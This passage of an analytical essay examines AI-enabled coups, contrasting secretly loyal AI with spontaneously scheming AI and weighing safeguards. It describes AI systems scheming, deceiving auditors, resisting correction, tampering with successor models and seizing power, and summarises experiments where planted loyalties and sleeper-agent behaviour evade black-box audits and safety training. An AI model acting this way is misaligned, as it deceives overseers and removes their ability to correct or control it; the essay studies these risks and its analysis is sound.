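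*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they also assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose their power. Mass unemployment or a political revolt might interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that the same process weakens people's ability to resist, since companies could use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. That is plausible late in the process, but early on voters would still have most of their influence.

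### Disputes about the categories

Well before the coup report, critics had complained that the distinction between accident and misuse describes hardly anything accurately. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, compared most existential risk from AI to climate change. He thought "accident" made a catastrophe sound unpredictable and so excused developers who should have known better, while "misuse" made it sound as if a supervillain had destroyed the world on purpose. He thought almost nobody wants that, but many people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it in return for a large personal benefit.

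Several readers thought he was reading too much into the word "accident". Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah thought "structural" was the word that excused everyone, since it suggested that no particular person or organisation had done wrong. Another researcher, Steven Byrnes, wanted to keep a way to distinguish an AI that kills everyone against its makers' wishes from one that kills everyone because its makers wanted it to. Newcomers tended to assume he meant the second even after he had repeatedly explained that he meant the first.

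Byrnes nevertheless agreed with Krueger that the two categories don't cover everything. His example was a war in which each side's AI tries to win as instructed and humanity dies in the crossfire. Neither AI has disobeyed its makers, and Byrnes did not want to say that either side was necessarily a bad actor.

Krueger's complaint is hard to apply to the plotter in a coup, who is something like a villain. It applies better to the other people involved, such as the managers in the coup report who reject ethical limits on an AI engineer for the sake of productivity, and so make it easier for somebody to order a secret loyalty later. They aren't plotting, but if they knew the danger, "accident" understates their responsibility. A comment under Clarke and Whittlestone's clarifications of structural risk suggests using the law's finer distinctions between degrees of fault. On that scale, the plotter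 acts with intent, a manager who knows that leaving out the limits might help a coup is reckless, and one who should have known is negligent.

Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone had already offered a different defence of the scheme in those clarifications. They treat structure as a perspective that an analyst can take on any risk, so the same event can also be an accident or misuse. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, a question that Krueger's comparison with climate change invites. It is better to ask how much a given risk would fall if people's incentives changed. They explain the avalanche comparison in a similar way. If many hikers could set off the slide, preventing it by restraining hikers would mean restraining all of them, and it may be easier to move the path away from the steep slope.

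This defence works well for coups, because it lets an investigator blame the plotter and a legislature ask why one person could command so many machines. But it also means that "structural" no longer sorts risks into groups. Clarke later came to doubt that the concept was worth having, writing in a comment that it mostly introduces unnecessary and confusing abstraction. He argued that things go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, often all at once, and that it is unclear what calling a case "mostly" one of them would mean. This is a fair complaint about labels, but the ten-person example suggests that the question behind the label can still have a fairly definite answer, provided people say which risk they mean and who else could have caused it.

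In *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024), Kyle Kilian tried to make the structural perspective more precise by distinguishing social conditions that come before an AI hazard, AI systems that come before a social hazard, and harmful feedback loops between the two. All three fit the coup argument. Military rivalry may rush armies into automation, robots that obey one commander may weaken a constitution, and a ruler who gains power this way can use it to acquire more AI.

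Kilian also gives a historical example of how quickly such loops can change what people will tolerate. Before the First World War, all sides considered unrestricted submarine warfare unthinkable, but after Germany adopted it, the others followed. A first use of robot soldiers against a legislature might likewise make a second easier. But Kilian admits that it is hard to tell which cause came first, and his definition is so broad that most AI risks count as having structural roots. He proposes studying these interactions with simulations, which would test the framework better than more examples would.

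Other researchers have sorted the same dangers differently. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a study of research literature, puts "AI-assisted coups" among domain-specific risks, next to weapon design and cyberattacks. It puts backdoors, which somebody could use to stage a coup, under a lack of monitoring. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) rates each risk on several scales, including intent and the number of agents involved, instead of assigning it to one category. It rates gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents. On those scales, a coup would be intentional and involve few agents, and the Oversight Council would fall somewhere between a coup and gradual loss of control.

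### How concentrated AI was by late 2026

Developments in 2025 and 2026 give some indication of whether the conditions for a coup or for gradual concentration of power are emerging. One such condition is unequal access to the best systems, and developers have become more willing to restrict who can use them. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, then made this a regular practice. Its November announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes one underlying model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos.

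This is still far from a few executives keeping the best AI for themselves. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos* (2026) argues that rival developers will soon match such capabilities and open models eventually will too. The first prediction has held up. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The test had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

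The spread of hacking ability makes it harder for one company to keep a decisive advantage, but it also lets a smaller group carry out a well-timed attack on a country's digital infrastructure. There are therefore more possible plotters, each with less of an advantage. Kilian describes a similar disagreement about open models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that controlling who gets them takes power away from individuals. But people who download a model can remove its safeguards with basic retraining.

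AI research is more automated now than when the coup report came out. Anthropic estimated in September 2026, partly from its own models' ratings, that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* reported that in October its agents finished an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

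Invention has proved harder to automate than routine work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to come up with a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The better model achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. So a chief executive who wanted AI to do secret research would still need human researchers for important parts of it, but the trend is towards needing fewer.

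The evidence against a single dominant project is stronger. Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities when Anthropic released it on 9 November 2026, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so five points was roughly four months of progress. On 17 November Epoch AI reported, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that OpenAI's newest model had roughly tied Fable on the index. Fable did considerably better on tasks from Epoch's own work, so the index misses some differences. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from China and are only some months behind.

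These comparisons cover only released models, and the leading companies have stronger unreleased ones. A small gap could also grow quickly. If AI research sped up as much as Davidson thinks possible, to three years of progress in four months, a company four months behind would be about three years of progress behind.

Close competition also does little to prevent some of the other routes. A president could buy obedient robots from any of several equally good suppliers. In Hadshar's milder scenarios, a fairly broad set of AI companies and governments could hold power together while elections stop mattering much. And in Kulveit and colleagues' account, competition forces people to hand over control, so evenly matched companies might make gradual disempowerment more likely.

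### Whether power will stay distributed by default

80,000 Hours takes seriously the possibility that nothing so extreme will happen. The most useful AI capabilities, such as persuasion, may be quite limited, or automated research may speed up progress only slightly. If companies keep competing for customers, ordinary people will get better AI too, which could even out differences in ability. AI might also make governments more transparent and let citizens participate more directly in decisions.

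Existing institutions may also respond well. Voters, journalists, courts and rival politicians all stand to lose from an extreme concentration of power, and many of them are already powerful. They could tax the gains from automation and regulate how companies use large AI workforces. Worries about misalignment might also discourage a would-be ruler from attempting a coup with AI systems that might act against him.

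Forecasts of when AI could make human labour unnecessary are of limited use. 80,000 Hours cites a 2023 survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance of AI being able to do all human tasks by 2047. When they were asked about automating all occupations, the date was 2116. AI has advanced a great deal since the survey, but a gap of 69 years between two similar questions suggests that the respondents had no firm view.

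Institutions have the best chance of adapting if change is gradual, because legislators and courts will have time to see what is happening. Rapid progress would give them less time, and it is also what would most help a plotter. But if change is slow, each step may look too small to resist. Blocking one merger or refusing one contract for military robots would mean giving something up immediately, while the benefit would depend on what everybody else did afterwards. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought countries could sometimes overcome this kind of problem, and cited the Montreal Protocol, in which governments agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Davidson and colleagues are also hopeful, because as long as nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power, even powerful leaders have an interest in making sure that nobody can.

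## Whether a secretly loyal AI is misused or misaligned

Suppose an army buys drone-control software that the developer's chief executive has secretly made loyal to himself. If the drones later help him seize power, he has clearly misused AI, since the software did what he wanted. To the army's officers, though, this looks like misalignment, because they bought a system to serve the state and it had a hidden aim they never gave it. Under the 2019 scheme, the harm looks like misuse from his point of view and an accident from theirs.

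The developers and users of a secretly loyal AI intended different things, so defining misalignment as the pursuit of goals that developers or users did not intend doesn't settle whether the AI is misused or misaligned. Even "the developer" is ambiguous, because the chief executive wanted the loyalty but most of his staff and shareholders presumably did not.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines secret loyalty much as Davidson and colleagues do. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, Kwon and colleagues' summary of the paper, adds that someone must have caused the loyalty deliberately. This requirement separates secret loyalty from scheming by definition, but an officer watching the drones turn on the government could not observe the difference.

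### Four cases

Comparing the chief executive's drones with some related cases is helpful. In each case, the developer is the company or project that trains the system, and the deployer is the institution that uses it.

| Case | Does the AI do what its developer meant? | Does it do what its deployer meant? | Is a person to blame? | What might catch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI schemes spontaneously for goals of its own | No | No | Nobody planned it, though developers may have been careless | Tests for hidden goals, and monitoring once the AI is in use |
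| An AI is secretly loyal to a chief executive | Yes for the chief executive, no for the rest of the company | No | Yes, the chief executive and any helpers | The same tests and monitoring, plus checks on training data and on who had access to it |
| An army's AI is openly loyal to a president | Yes | Yes for the president, perhaps not for the legislature or the courts | Yes, if the president abuses it | Legislators, courts, procurement officials, and developers who refuse to build it |
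| A plotter relies on an AI that only pretends to be loyal to him | No | No | Yes for the coup, though he never meant the AI to rule | Tests for hidden goals, or anything that exposes the plot |

Neither the spontaneous schemer nor the duped plotter's AI does what any human meant it to do. An engineer who asked only about intentions could not tell the two cases apart, although the plotter's case involves a serious crime and the other may involve none. A secretly loyal AI, by contrast, does what one person intended, while everyone else who deals with it is deceived.

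Tests for hidden goals are useful in every case except the president's. His drones could pass all of them.

### Open loyalty to a president

Filan remarked to Davidson on AXRP that the technology behind such an army is "just alignment". Alignment researchers hope to get AI to do what a person wants, and they would have succeeded if the army did what the president wanted. Better methods for making AI follow its users' intentions would make the army more dependable for him, even if he told it to ignore a court.

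Davidson did not think that solving alignment would make this kind of coup much more likely. A president who knew his AI was misaligned would be unwise to give it an army. But alignment researchers mostly worry about AI that seems aligned and isn't, and a president with an AI like that would go ahead anyway. In that case, solving alignment would mainly affect whether the president or the AI held power afterwards. Davidson did allow that if everybody knew alignment was unsolved, fear of AI might hold a president back, and a well-known solution would remove that fear.

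It is also hard to say when the misuse begins. Davidson expects a president with a loyal robot army would use no more force than he needed, since he would still want people to see him as legitimate. He might ignore one check on his power and later another, and have the drones send protesters home without shooting anyone. The developers would have finished their work long before, and an auditor who inspected the drones on delivery would have found that they did what the contract described.

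One reply is that such an army is misaligned with society or with the law. People do use the word that way, but doing so makes alignment partly a political question. An engineer can measure how reliably a drone obeys the president, but not how much authority a president ought to have. This makes open loyalty the hardest case for anyone who equates alignment with safety. They can say that a secretly loyal system deceived the people it was supposed to serve, but the president's system deceives nobody.

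Developers could instead give AI systems values of their own, so that the systems would refuse to help with a coup whoever gave the order. This would reduce the danger from a human ruler but add some danger from AI, because a system that acts on its own view of who is entitled to give orders might also resist people who are entitled to correct it.

### Whether a plotter should fear his own AI

Filan hoped that a chief executive would be too afraid of his own AI to plant a secret loyalty in it. As far as Filan could tell, a secret loyalty is basically the same as deceptive misalignment, so an executive who planted one would prove that an AI could deceive its overseers, perhaps including him. If it deceived him too, the AI would end up with the power it won for him.

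Davidson replied that being able to deceive is different from being inclined to. The company would know that its AI was able to deceive, but might have good reason to think it wasn't inclined to, perhaps from studying the AI's internal workings throughout training. Davidson also doubted that the company would have learned much about the AI's ability to deceive. An AI can easily pass a test it has been taught to pass, and outside auditors' tests may be much cruder than the company's. An AI that fools the auditors with the company's help might still fail a more sophisticated test it was never prepared for.

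Davidson also strongly expects secret loyalties to become feasible before scheming does, because a scheming AI has to succeed without help and at the first attempt. A human plotter could have a million very capable AI systems work on the deception beforehand. Davidson compared the gap to the difference between what he could figure out in a few seconds and what a large civilisation could achieve with a research effort.

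This seems right for simple loyalties, which researchers have already built, but it is less certain for the loyalties that Davidson fears most. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report on protecting AI systems from tampering, argue that a sophisticated secret loyalty differs from a basic backdoor mainly in how capable the AI is. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, while a sophisticated loyalty needs an AI that can make its own plans and adapt them to avoid detection. Banerjee and Aarne thought that existing models could not yet do this on an attacker's behalf, but might be able to in the near future. They reached almost the same judgement about a misaligned AI tampering with its successor. A plotter can do some of the planning in advance, but if his AI has to improvise for years inside an army, it will need many of the same abilities as a misaligned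 AI that schemes.

Filan still had some hope. If the head of an AI company is 95% confident that his AI has no secret aims of its own, he would still be taking a one-in-twenty chance of bringing on an AI takeover, which is a lot to risk for somebody who already has a comfortable life. But a company ready to release the AI would already have accepted some of that risk, so Davidson asked how much the plot would add. He could see that training an AI in strategic deception would give it frightening abilities, but not why it would turn the AI against the person it was trained to serve.

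Filan still thought that a plotter's success would be some evidence that the AI had already been hiding something. That evidence is stronger when an AI with no hidden aims would be less likely to take on the loyalty. Suppose the executive initially sees a 5% chance that his AI is scheming, and a scheming AI would always pretend to be loyal. Success should raise his estimate to only about 6% if an honest AI would take on the loyalty 80% of the time, but to about 21% if it would do so 20% of the time. A plotter therefore has most reason to worry when the loyalty was hard to instil and the attempt seemed to work anyway, and the earliest plotters are the most likely to be in that position.

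### Whose takeover it is

A plotter who dismissed these worries could carry out a successful coup and still not be in charge. Finnveden, who co-wrote the coup report, suggested in an online forum after it came out that a plotter ending up in power would be good evidence that alignment was going well. The plotter has to trust his AI to seize power, and he can't easily use people to control it, because most people would oppose the coup. The AI would therefore have an excellent chance to keep the power for itself.

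Another commenter doubted that this would show much, because a misaligned AI that had taken over the United States through a human might still find that person useful while it gathered more power. The commenter also thought that people careless enough to allow such a coup would probably have neglected basic work on alignment too.

Finnveden conceded the point about usefulness, and said it raised a question of definition. Suppose the AIs are almost guaranteed to end up in control, but for now they keep the human leader, who believes he is in charge, because this is convenient for international politics. Finnveden didn't choose between calling this a human takeover and an AI takeover, because he thought the label made no practical difference to how much a human takeover would lower the eventual chance of an AI takeover.

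The label matters for deciding whether the coup was misuse, and it may be better to answer separately who holds power and who is responsible. If the AIs could remove the ruler whenever they liked and he could not remove them, they hold the power. He is still responsible for the coup, because he planned it and knew it was illegitimate. His mistake about who would benefit does not excuse him, just as a burglar is still guilty if an accomplice runs off with the money.

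In practice, perhaps nobody would know which kind of takeover had happened. The AIs would carry out the ruler's orders as long as the orders suited them, so he would learn very little about this from ruling. The difference would show only when he wanted something the AIs did not.

### Experiments with hidden goals

If the same methods detected planted and accidental goals equally well, there would be less reason to distinguish secret loyalty from scheming. Researchers have studied detection mainly with goals they planted themselves, which lets them check whether an auditor has found the planted goal.

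In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues found that the bad behaviour of sleeper agents survived safety training. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) notes that training meant to draw out and correct the behaviour could hide it instead. Other researchers later found that simple measurements of the models' internal activity could detect sleeper agents, but they did not establish whether the measurements would work on a deceptive model trained to resist detection.

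Marks and colleagues (2025) ran an auditing game with a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in how its answers were graded, and three of the four teams found it. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same challenge to an AI agent that could chat with the model, analyse data and examine the model's internal workings. The agent found the hidden objective 42% of the time. In one example, it guessed from the model's internal activity that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this with a test.

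One hidden objective is a narrow basis for conclusions, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built four models for each of 14 hidden behaviours, using a different combination of training methods for each of the four. One behaviour was a secret loyalty, in which the model subtly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests when discussing policy. Others included flattery, invented citations and hostility to AI regulation. An AI investigator examined each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour each time. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

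The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with an ordinary chat interface and 58% with the best tool, which used another AI to produce a wide variety of prompts. Average success varied even more with how the researchers had trained the models. For the same 14 behaviours, it was 51.3% with the easiest training combination and 22.2% with the hardest.

One of the models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else, so it favoured a particular group much as a loyal model would. The investigator rarely noticed this through chat alone. A tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation revealed the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model, because the imaginary users kept saying they worked at Anthropic.

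Lamerton and Roger tested loyalty to a person more directly. They trained three sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5 to favour a particular politician. The model encouraged users to act, even violently, if they already held extreme views and acting on them would help the politician. Otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant. The loyal behaviour appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to bring it out, compared with at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the extreme views and at most 1% of those about a different politician.

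They then audited the models with five questioning techniques, giving the auditor different amounts of information. The techniques never detected the loyalty when the auditor did not know which politician the model was loyal to, even if the auditor knew what sort of conversation would reveal it. When the auditor knew the politician but not the sort of conversation, the most successful technique worked in 17% of attempts on one of the models. Across all the techniques and the three main models, the rate was about 5%.

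An automated auditor with full information brought out the loyal behaviour in 40 to 50% of its runs. But it also got loyal-looking answers in 70% of runs on an untouched copy of the smallest model, which had no secret loyalty. An auditor can therefore produce false positives as well as miss real loyalties.

Inspecting the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had an AI monitor rate 100 random conversations from each dataset for how concerning they were. When an eighth of the data was planted, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were planted. When about 3% was planted, one of the three with the highest rating was. These numbers are small, but a single suspicious conversation could be enough to start an investigation. Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker might produce data that looks innocent.

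These results suggest that the origin of a hidden goal affects how hard it is to find, but not always in the same direction. A planted goal may be easier to find because the data used to plant it may still exist. Sheshadri and colleagues also caution that deliberate training of this kind changes a small, recognisable part of a model, whereas a goal that emerged by itself might be spread more widely and be harder to spot. But a person who plants a goal can also train the model not to reveal it, and the AuditBench models trained most strongly against confessing were generally harder to audit.

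None of these experiments compared planted goals with accidental ones, so they can't show which effect is larger. The models were also much simpler than the AI in Davidson's scenarios. They had to conceal a fixed habit, but did not have to plan a seizure of power over several years.

### The case that the line collapses

Katja Grace argued in *Misalignment and misuse* (2020), well before the coup report appeared, that misuse and misalignment could not be cleanly separated. She took misuse to mean that the people involved wanted the bad outcome, and misalignment to mean that the AI wanted it and its human creators did not. She kept accidents as a third category, for errors that produced outcomes those in power did not want. In her example, Bob buys an AI that plans business strategy and will make his company thrive, even though he suspects that if everyone buys such systems, the AIs will control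 everything within several hundred years.

The AI systems eventually use all the resources in the universe to run many thriving 21st-century businesses. This looks like misalignment, because the AIs' strange values prevail. But it also looks like misuse, because people like Bob knowingly chose the outcome. Legislators who left the choice to Bob may also have made an error. Grace concluded that the result required both a human misuser and a misaligned AI, and that this was a natural way for an economy to destroy the future rather than a strange exception.

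People who defend AI systems have practical reasons to agree. Banerjee and Aarne list company insiders, misaligned AI, foreign states and terrorists as possible attackers, and recommend the same four kinds of defence against all of them: securing the computers used for training, auditing the data, auditing the model, and monitoring the AI in use. A misaligned AI that helped with research could tamper with its successor's training to pass on its goals, much as an AI secretly loyal to a chief executive could pass on that loyalty. An engineer who discovered the tampering would have to stop it before finding out who or what was behind it.

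The resemblance also grows as a loyalty becomes broader. Kwon and colleagues describe two ways a loyalty can broaden. The model can look for opportunities in every interaction instead of acting only when a specific signal appears. It can also judge for itself what would help its principal instead of taking one fixed action. A model with a narrow loyalty is like sabotaged software, while one with a broad loyalty behaves like a scheming agent that happens to have a human beneficiary. In the discussion below the research agenda, one commenter says that if superintelligent AI arrives and people may not be able to control it, the problem feels very similar to the standard worries about alignment.

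But Grace's example differs from a secret loyalty, because Bob's AI would have had equally strange values if he had never existed, whereas the drones would have had no hidden loyalty without the chief executive. The case for dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment is therefore strongest when a human and an AI with different aims cause a disaster together, as with the duped plotter.

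### The case that the line holds

Whatever happens inside a secretly loyal AI, someone is responsible for the loyalty, and people have long experience of finding and punishing wrongdoers. Banerjee and Aarne mention Volkswagen's emissions fraud as a warning about power without accountability, but it is also a useful precedent for assigning responsibility. The cars' software recognised official tests and cut emissions only while they lasted, so from a regulator's point of view the cars behaved deceptively. The authorities pursued the company without attributing any intent to the software, and Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle the American claims about its diesel cars.

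Fear of prison can also persuade an employee not to give an AI a secret loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne expect the threat of prosecution to deter some insiders, whereas a misaligned AI risks being retrained or taken out of service. An AI does not choose to become misaligned, however. By the time a threat could influence it, it already has the wrong goals, so the threat mostly gives it a reason to hide them.

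A human plot is likely to leave witnesses as well as records. Davidson told AXRP that the people who shape a model's character near the end of training would be best placed to insert a loyalty, and that an ideal conspiracy would also include those who test the model for misalignment. The first group could act alone if it could see the tests. Companies can therefore make a plot harder by keeping the two groups' work separate, so that plotters have to recruit more people who might report them.

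Kwon and colleagues add that secret loyalties, unlike accidental misalignment, favour a specific principal. Auditors can therefore list people and governments with a motive and check whether the model treats any of them specially. Lamerton and Roger tried this on a small scale. When their questions described the right circumstances, one model showed the loyal behaviour in 18% of responses about the real principal, compared with 4 to 8% for each of four other politicians.

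That only helps if the list includes the AI's actual principal. Fifty possible principals and fifty possible circumstances would make 2,500 combinations, so auditing each one 20 times would take 50,000 audits. A wealthy developer could perhaps afford this, but the audits would still miss the loyalty if it depended on a circumstance that wasn't among the fifty.

The argument from deterrence is weakest for senior executives, the people Davidson worries about most, because they can often override security controls, explain away unusual access and influence internal reviews. Banerjee and Aarne think that American espionage law clearly covers insiders who work for a foreign government. Other cases would probably come under a law on computer fraud, but as far as they know, no court has decided whether it applies to employees who use authorized access to subvert a model. A plotter who wins may also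 control the courts. And if AI systems have replaced most of the staff, there will be fewer witnesses to threaten or persuade.

Even so, the distinction matters after somebody discovers a secret loyalty. Investigators would want to know who ordered it, who helped, and which other systems that person had reached. If the hidden goal had arisen by accident, they would need to know which part of training produced it and whether other models had gone through the same training. Engineers testing a model before release can ignore the distinction for much of their work, because they have to look for both kinds of hidden goal.

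### Redrawing the line around the principal

Neither argument works well for the president's army, where nobody has hidden anything and the AI does what it was built to do. A third view is that people should ask whom an AI system serves and whether that person has a legitimate claim to its loyalty. On this view, the chief executive's drones and the president's belong together because both give one person control over force that should be accountable to the public. It matters less that only one of them is secret. The spontaneous schemer is a separate problem because it serves no human.

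Kwon and colleagues go part of the way towards this. They define secret loyalty by its principal, but also divide loyalties by whether people know about them. They think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny might deal with open loyalties, such as instructions that a company publishes about how its model should behave. Secret loyalties are designed to escape that scrutiny, so they need technical solutions. This is a sensible division of labour for researchers. But public scrutiny won't stop a president who has enough support to get his way, so disclosure alone can't make a loyalty legitimate.

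An incident from July 2025 shows why it helps to ask who an AI's principal is separately from what anyone intended. Users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said that it had not intended this and that the behaviour came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, the behaviour was an accident and not a secret loyalty as Kwon and colleagues define one, because nobody had caused it on purpose. It still favoured a particular person, much as a deliberate loyalty would have. A classification that covers only deliberate misuse and AI rebellion would miss an AI that comes to serve somebody powerful without anyone intending it.

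Deciding what makes a loyalty legitimate is difficult. Companies are entitled to a good deal of obedience from their products and staff. News organisations have editorial policies, and social media companies decide what their systems will remove. Banerjee and Aarne think people already find it hard to tell editorial standards from enforced loyalty, and that autonomous AI could erase the difference.

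Filan raised several problems with using the law, the obvious standard for governments. The American Constitution provides for an army and a navy but does not mention an air force, so an AI that read it very literally might be unsure whether the Air Force was legal. The United States began when colonists illegally broke away from Britain. An army of AIs that strictly enforced every law might have prevented that, and might also prevent people from escaping an authoritarian government today.

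Davidson agreed that even a careful version of legal obedience might lock in too much. He suggested that an AI could predict how the Supreme Court would settle a dispute if its judges were being reasonable and acting in good faith. Without this condition, the judges could join a coup and the AI would follow them. Filan thought good faith would be tricky to define, but Davidson pointed out that AI, like people, can work with standards nobody has specified exactly.

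He also thought that governments could not avoid the question by leaving it open. If California tried to secede illegally with the support of most of the country, an automated army would already be disposed to take one side or the other, or to do nothing.

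## What follows for priorities and safeguards

An auditor can start searching a model for hidden goals without knowing whether a person planted them. The distinction between a human coup and an AI takeover matters more to people deciding which work to fund or whether a country should merge its AI projects, because some measures that make a coup less likely could make an AI takeover more likely. The right choice in such cases depends partly on which of the two would be worse.

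### Safeguards against both risks

When Davidson and colleagues announced the coup report on LessWrong, one reader objected that preventing human takeovers might do harm by leaving more room for AI takeovers. Davidson appears to have written the longest reply, going through the main safeguards and arguing that most of them reduce both risks.

Alignment audits can find hidden goals whether someone planted them or they arose from misalignment, and fear of coups might lead to more audits than fear of misalignment would. Finnveden suggested that a government might insist on many more audits to protect itself from human plotters, and thought this would be a great result for both problems.

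Security against insiders also helps with both risks. A company can restrict who may alter a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves. This makes it harder for an executive to insert a secret loyalty. It also makes it harder for a misaligned AI, or people it has manipulated, to pass its goals on to the next generation of models, and Davidson thought that stopping this could be crucial. Another reader was equally worried about outsiders. Even if only a few trusted people control a model, a hacker could impersonate one of them or secretly change the training code, so the company needs strong defences against hackers too.

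Companies could also disclose their models' capabilities and how they use large amounts of computing power. Outsiders would then be more likely to notice an executive's private project or a misaligned AI running copies of itself. Davidson was less certain about this safeguard. Someone who trusted one company to win the race and solve alignment might fear that disclosure would hinder it, though he thought nobody should trust any company that much.

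Clear rules for AI in government and the armed forces would give both plotters and misaligned AI less room to exploit their positions. In an appendix to the coup report, Davidson and colleagues propose rules for legitimate uses of AI in military work, hacking, AI research and general strategy, and discuss how to handle ambiguous cases.

This overlap is a good reason for the same engineers to work on both risks, but funding only the shared safeguards would leave gaps. For example, preventing AI systems from being made openly loyal to a president requires laws and procurement rules, which alignment research alone would not produce. Dividing control of AI among many institutions makes a coup harder but offers little protection if they all use models with the same hidden flaw.

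### Where the safeguards conflict

Merging a country's AI work into one project would end the race between its developers but give plotters a single target. Davidson guessed that it would lower the risk from misalignment and raise the risk of human takeover. He therefore advised people worried about human takeover to be wary of opposing a central project, and people worried about AI takeover to be wary of pushing for one.

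80,000 Hours lists further benefits of extreme concentration. Great powers could not fight each other if one country held all the power, and terrorists would have less chance of making a bioweapon with AI if only one organisation had dangerous models. But competitors might take greater risks on the way to such a world, because losing would be so much worse for them. Davidson argued similarly that the possibility of human takeover makes racing more attractive, since the winner could dominate everyone else. If he is right, governments could ease the race by limiting what a winner may do with its lead, without merging the competitors.

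The coup report also has a section on making a central project "coup-proof", which would be useful if a government decided to build one anyway. Even if no coup happened, the project would leave some people without a say. One LessWrong reader worried about everyone outside the country that controlled the most powerful AI, and thought only control by the United Nations might be acceptable.

Wider access to AI helps other people check a ruler's claims and resist his plans, but it can also help criminals and terrorists. 80,000 Hours suggests sharing the best capabilities widely when this is safe, and otherwise with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors. This is a sensible compromise, because a legislature can use a powerful model to examine a military contract without making the model available to terrorists. Sharing with several bodies still gives thieves more places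 to steal the model from, and somebody has to decide which bodies to trust.

Government officials with more authority over AI companies could stop an executive from staging a coup, but they would also be better placed to stage one themselves. The danger depends on what authority they get and how many institutions share it. A power to direct a company's research might give one official command of its models, while a requirement to show audit results to the legislature, the courts and an independent regulator would not.

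The hardest choice may be how obedient to make the AI, since an AI that refuses illegitimate orders might also resist legitimate correction. The reader who favoured the United Nations wanted AI that follows people's intentions, because people can change their instructions later. This reader feared that giving an AI its own fixed values would be irreversible, and that the AI might take over at once because many people would never agree with those values.

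Another commenter replied that some training in values is still critical, and could be seen as an extension of training a model to refuse to help build a bomb or commit a coup. But a more capable model would have to recognise subtler attempts to misuse it, and training it to do so would increasingly give it values of its own. The commenter thought this would eventually be unsafe without better ways of teaching values.

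A model could refuse an order without resisting the people who want to retrain it. That would preserve much of the benefit of being able to correct the model, but it would stop a plotter only if he couldn't retrain it, so refusal has to come with controls on who may change the model. Companies sometimes make "helpful-only" models, which they train to follow instructions without the usual refusals. One commenter asked why these models need to exist. Another participant agreed that companies could plausibly train very useful internal models that still refused some requests, create less restricted versions only for particular tests, and delete those versions afterwards.

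Developers have begun to put both aims into their published rules. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, in a passage quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*. According to the summary in *Claude's new constitution*, Claude should also not undermine appropriate human oversight. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) rules out using its models to erode participation in civic processes. However, companies can rewrite these rules. Lawfare also published the criticism that a constitution normally protects the ruled by limiting the ruler's power, which Anthropic's document does not set out to do.

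### Which takeover would be worse

Davidson described the risk of AI-enabled coups as comparable in importance to AI takeover and much more neglected. 80,000 Hours ranks AI takeover as its top problem but also lists extreme power concentration among the most pressing. It knew of only a few dozen people working on AI-enabled power concentration, and fewer working on it full time. In September 2025 it knew of one public round of grants on the subject, worth $4 million, though more private funding was available.

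The importance of a takeover risk depends on how bad the takeover would be as well as how likely it is. Davidson leaned towards thinking that a human takeover of the world would be worse than an AI takeover in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, an essay he published in January 2025, three months before the coup report, and that Forethought later republished.

Davidson argued that evolution rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, and that people still often benefit from behaving badly, whereas developers can watch an AI throughout training and try to reward only good behaviour. He thought the models of the time were already kinder, more patient and more honest than most people, and he expected future AI to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would.

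An AI that seizes power is not a typical AI. Even if AI systems were better than people on average, Davidson thought the worst AI systems might be worse than the worst people, because he knew much less about the values of future AI systems than about human values.

Even if AI systems were morally better than humans on average, the ones that seized power could be worse than the humans who did. Suppose moral quality is normally distributed in each group, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for humans, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 for AI systems. If only those scoring below −2 would seize power, the humans who did so would average about −2.4 and the AI systems about −2.9.

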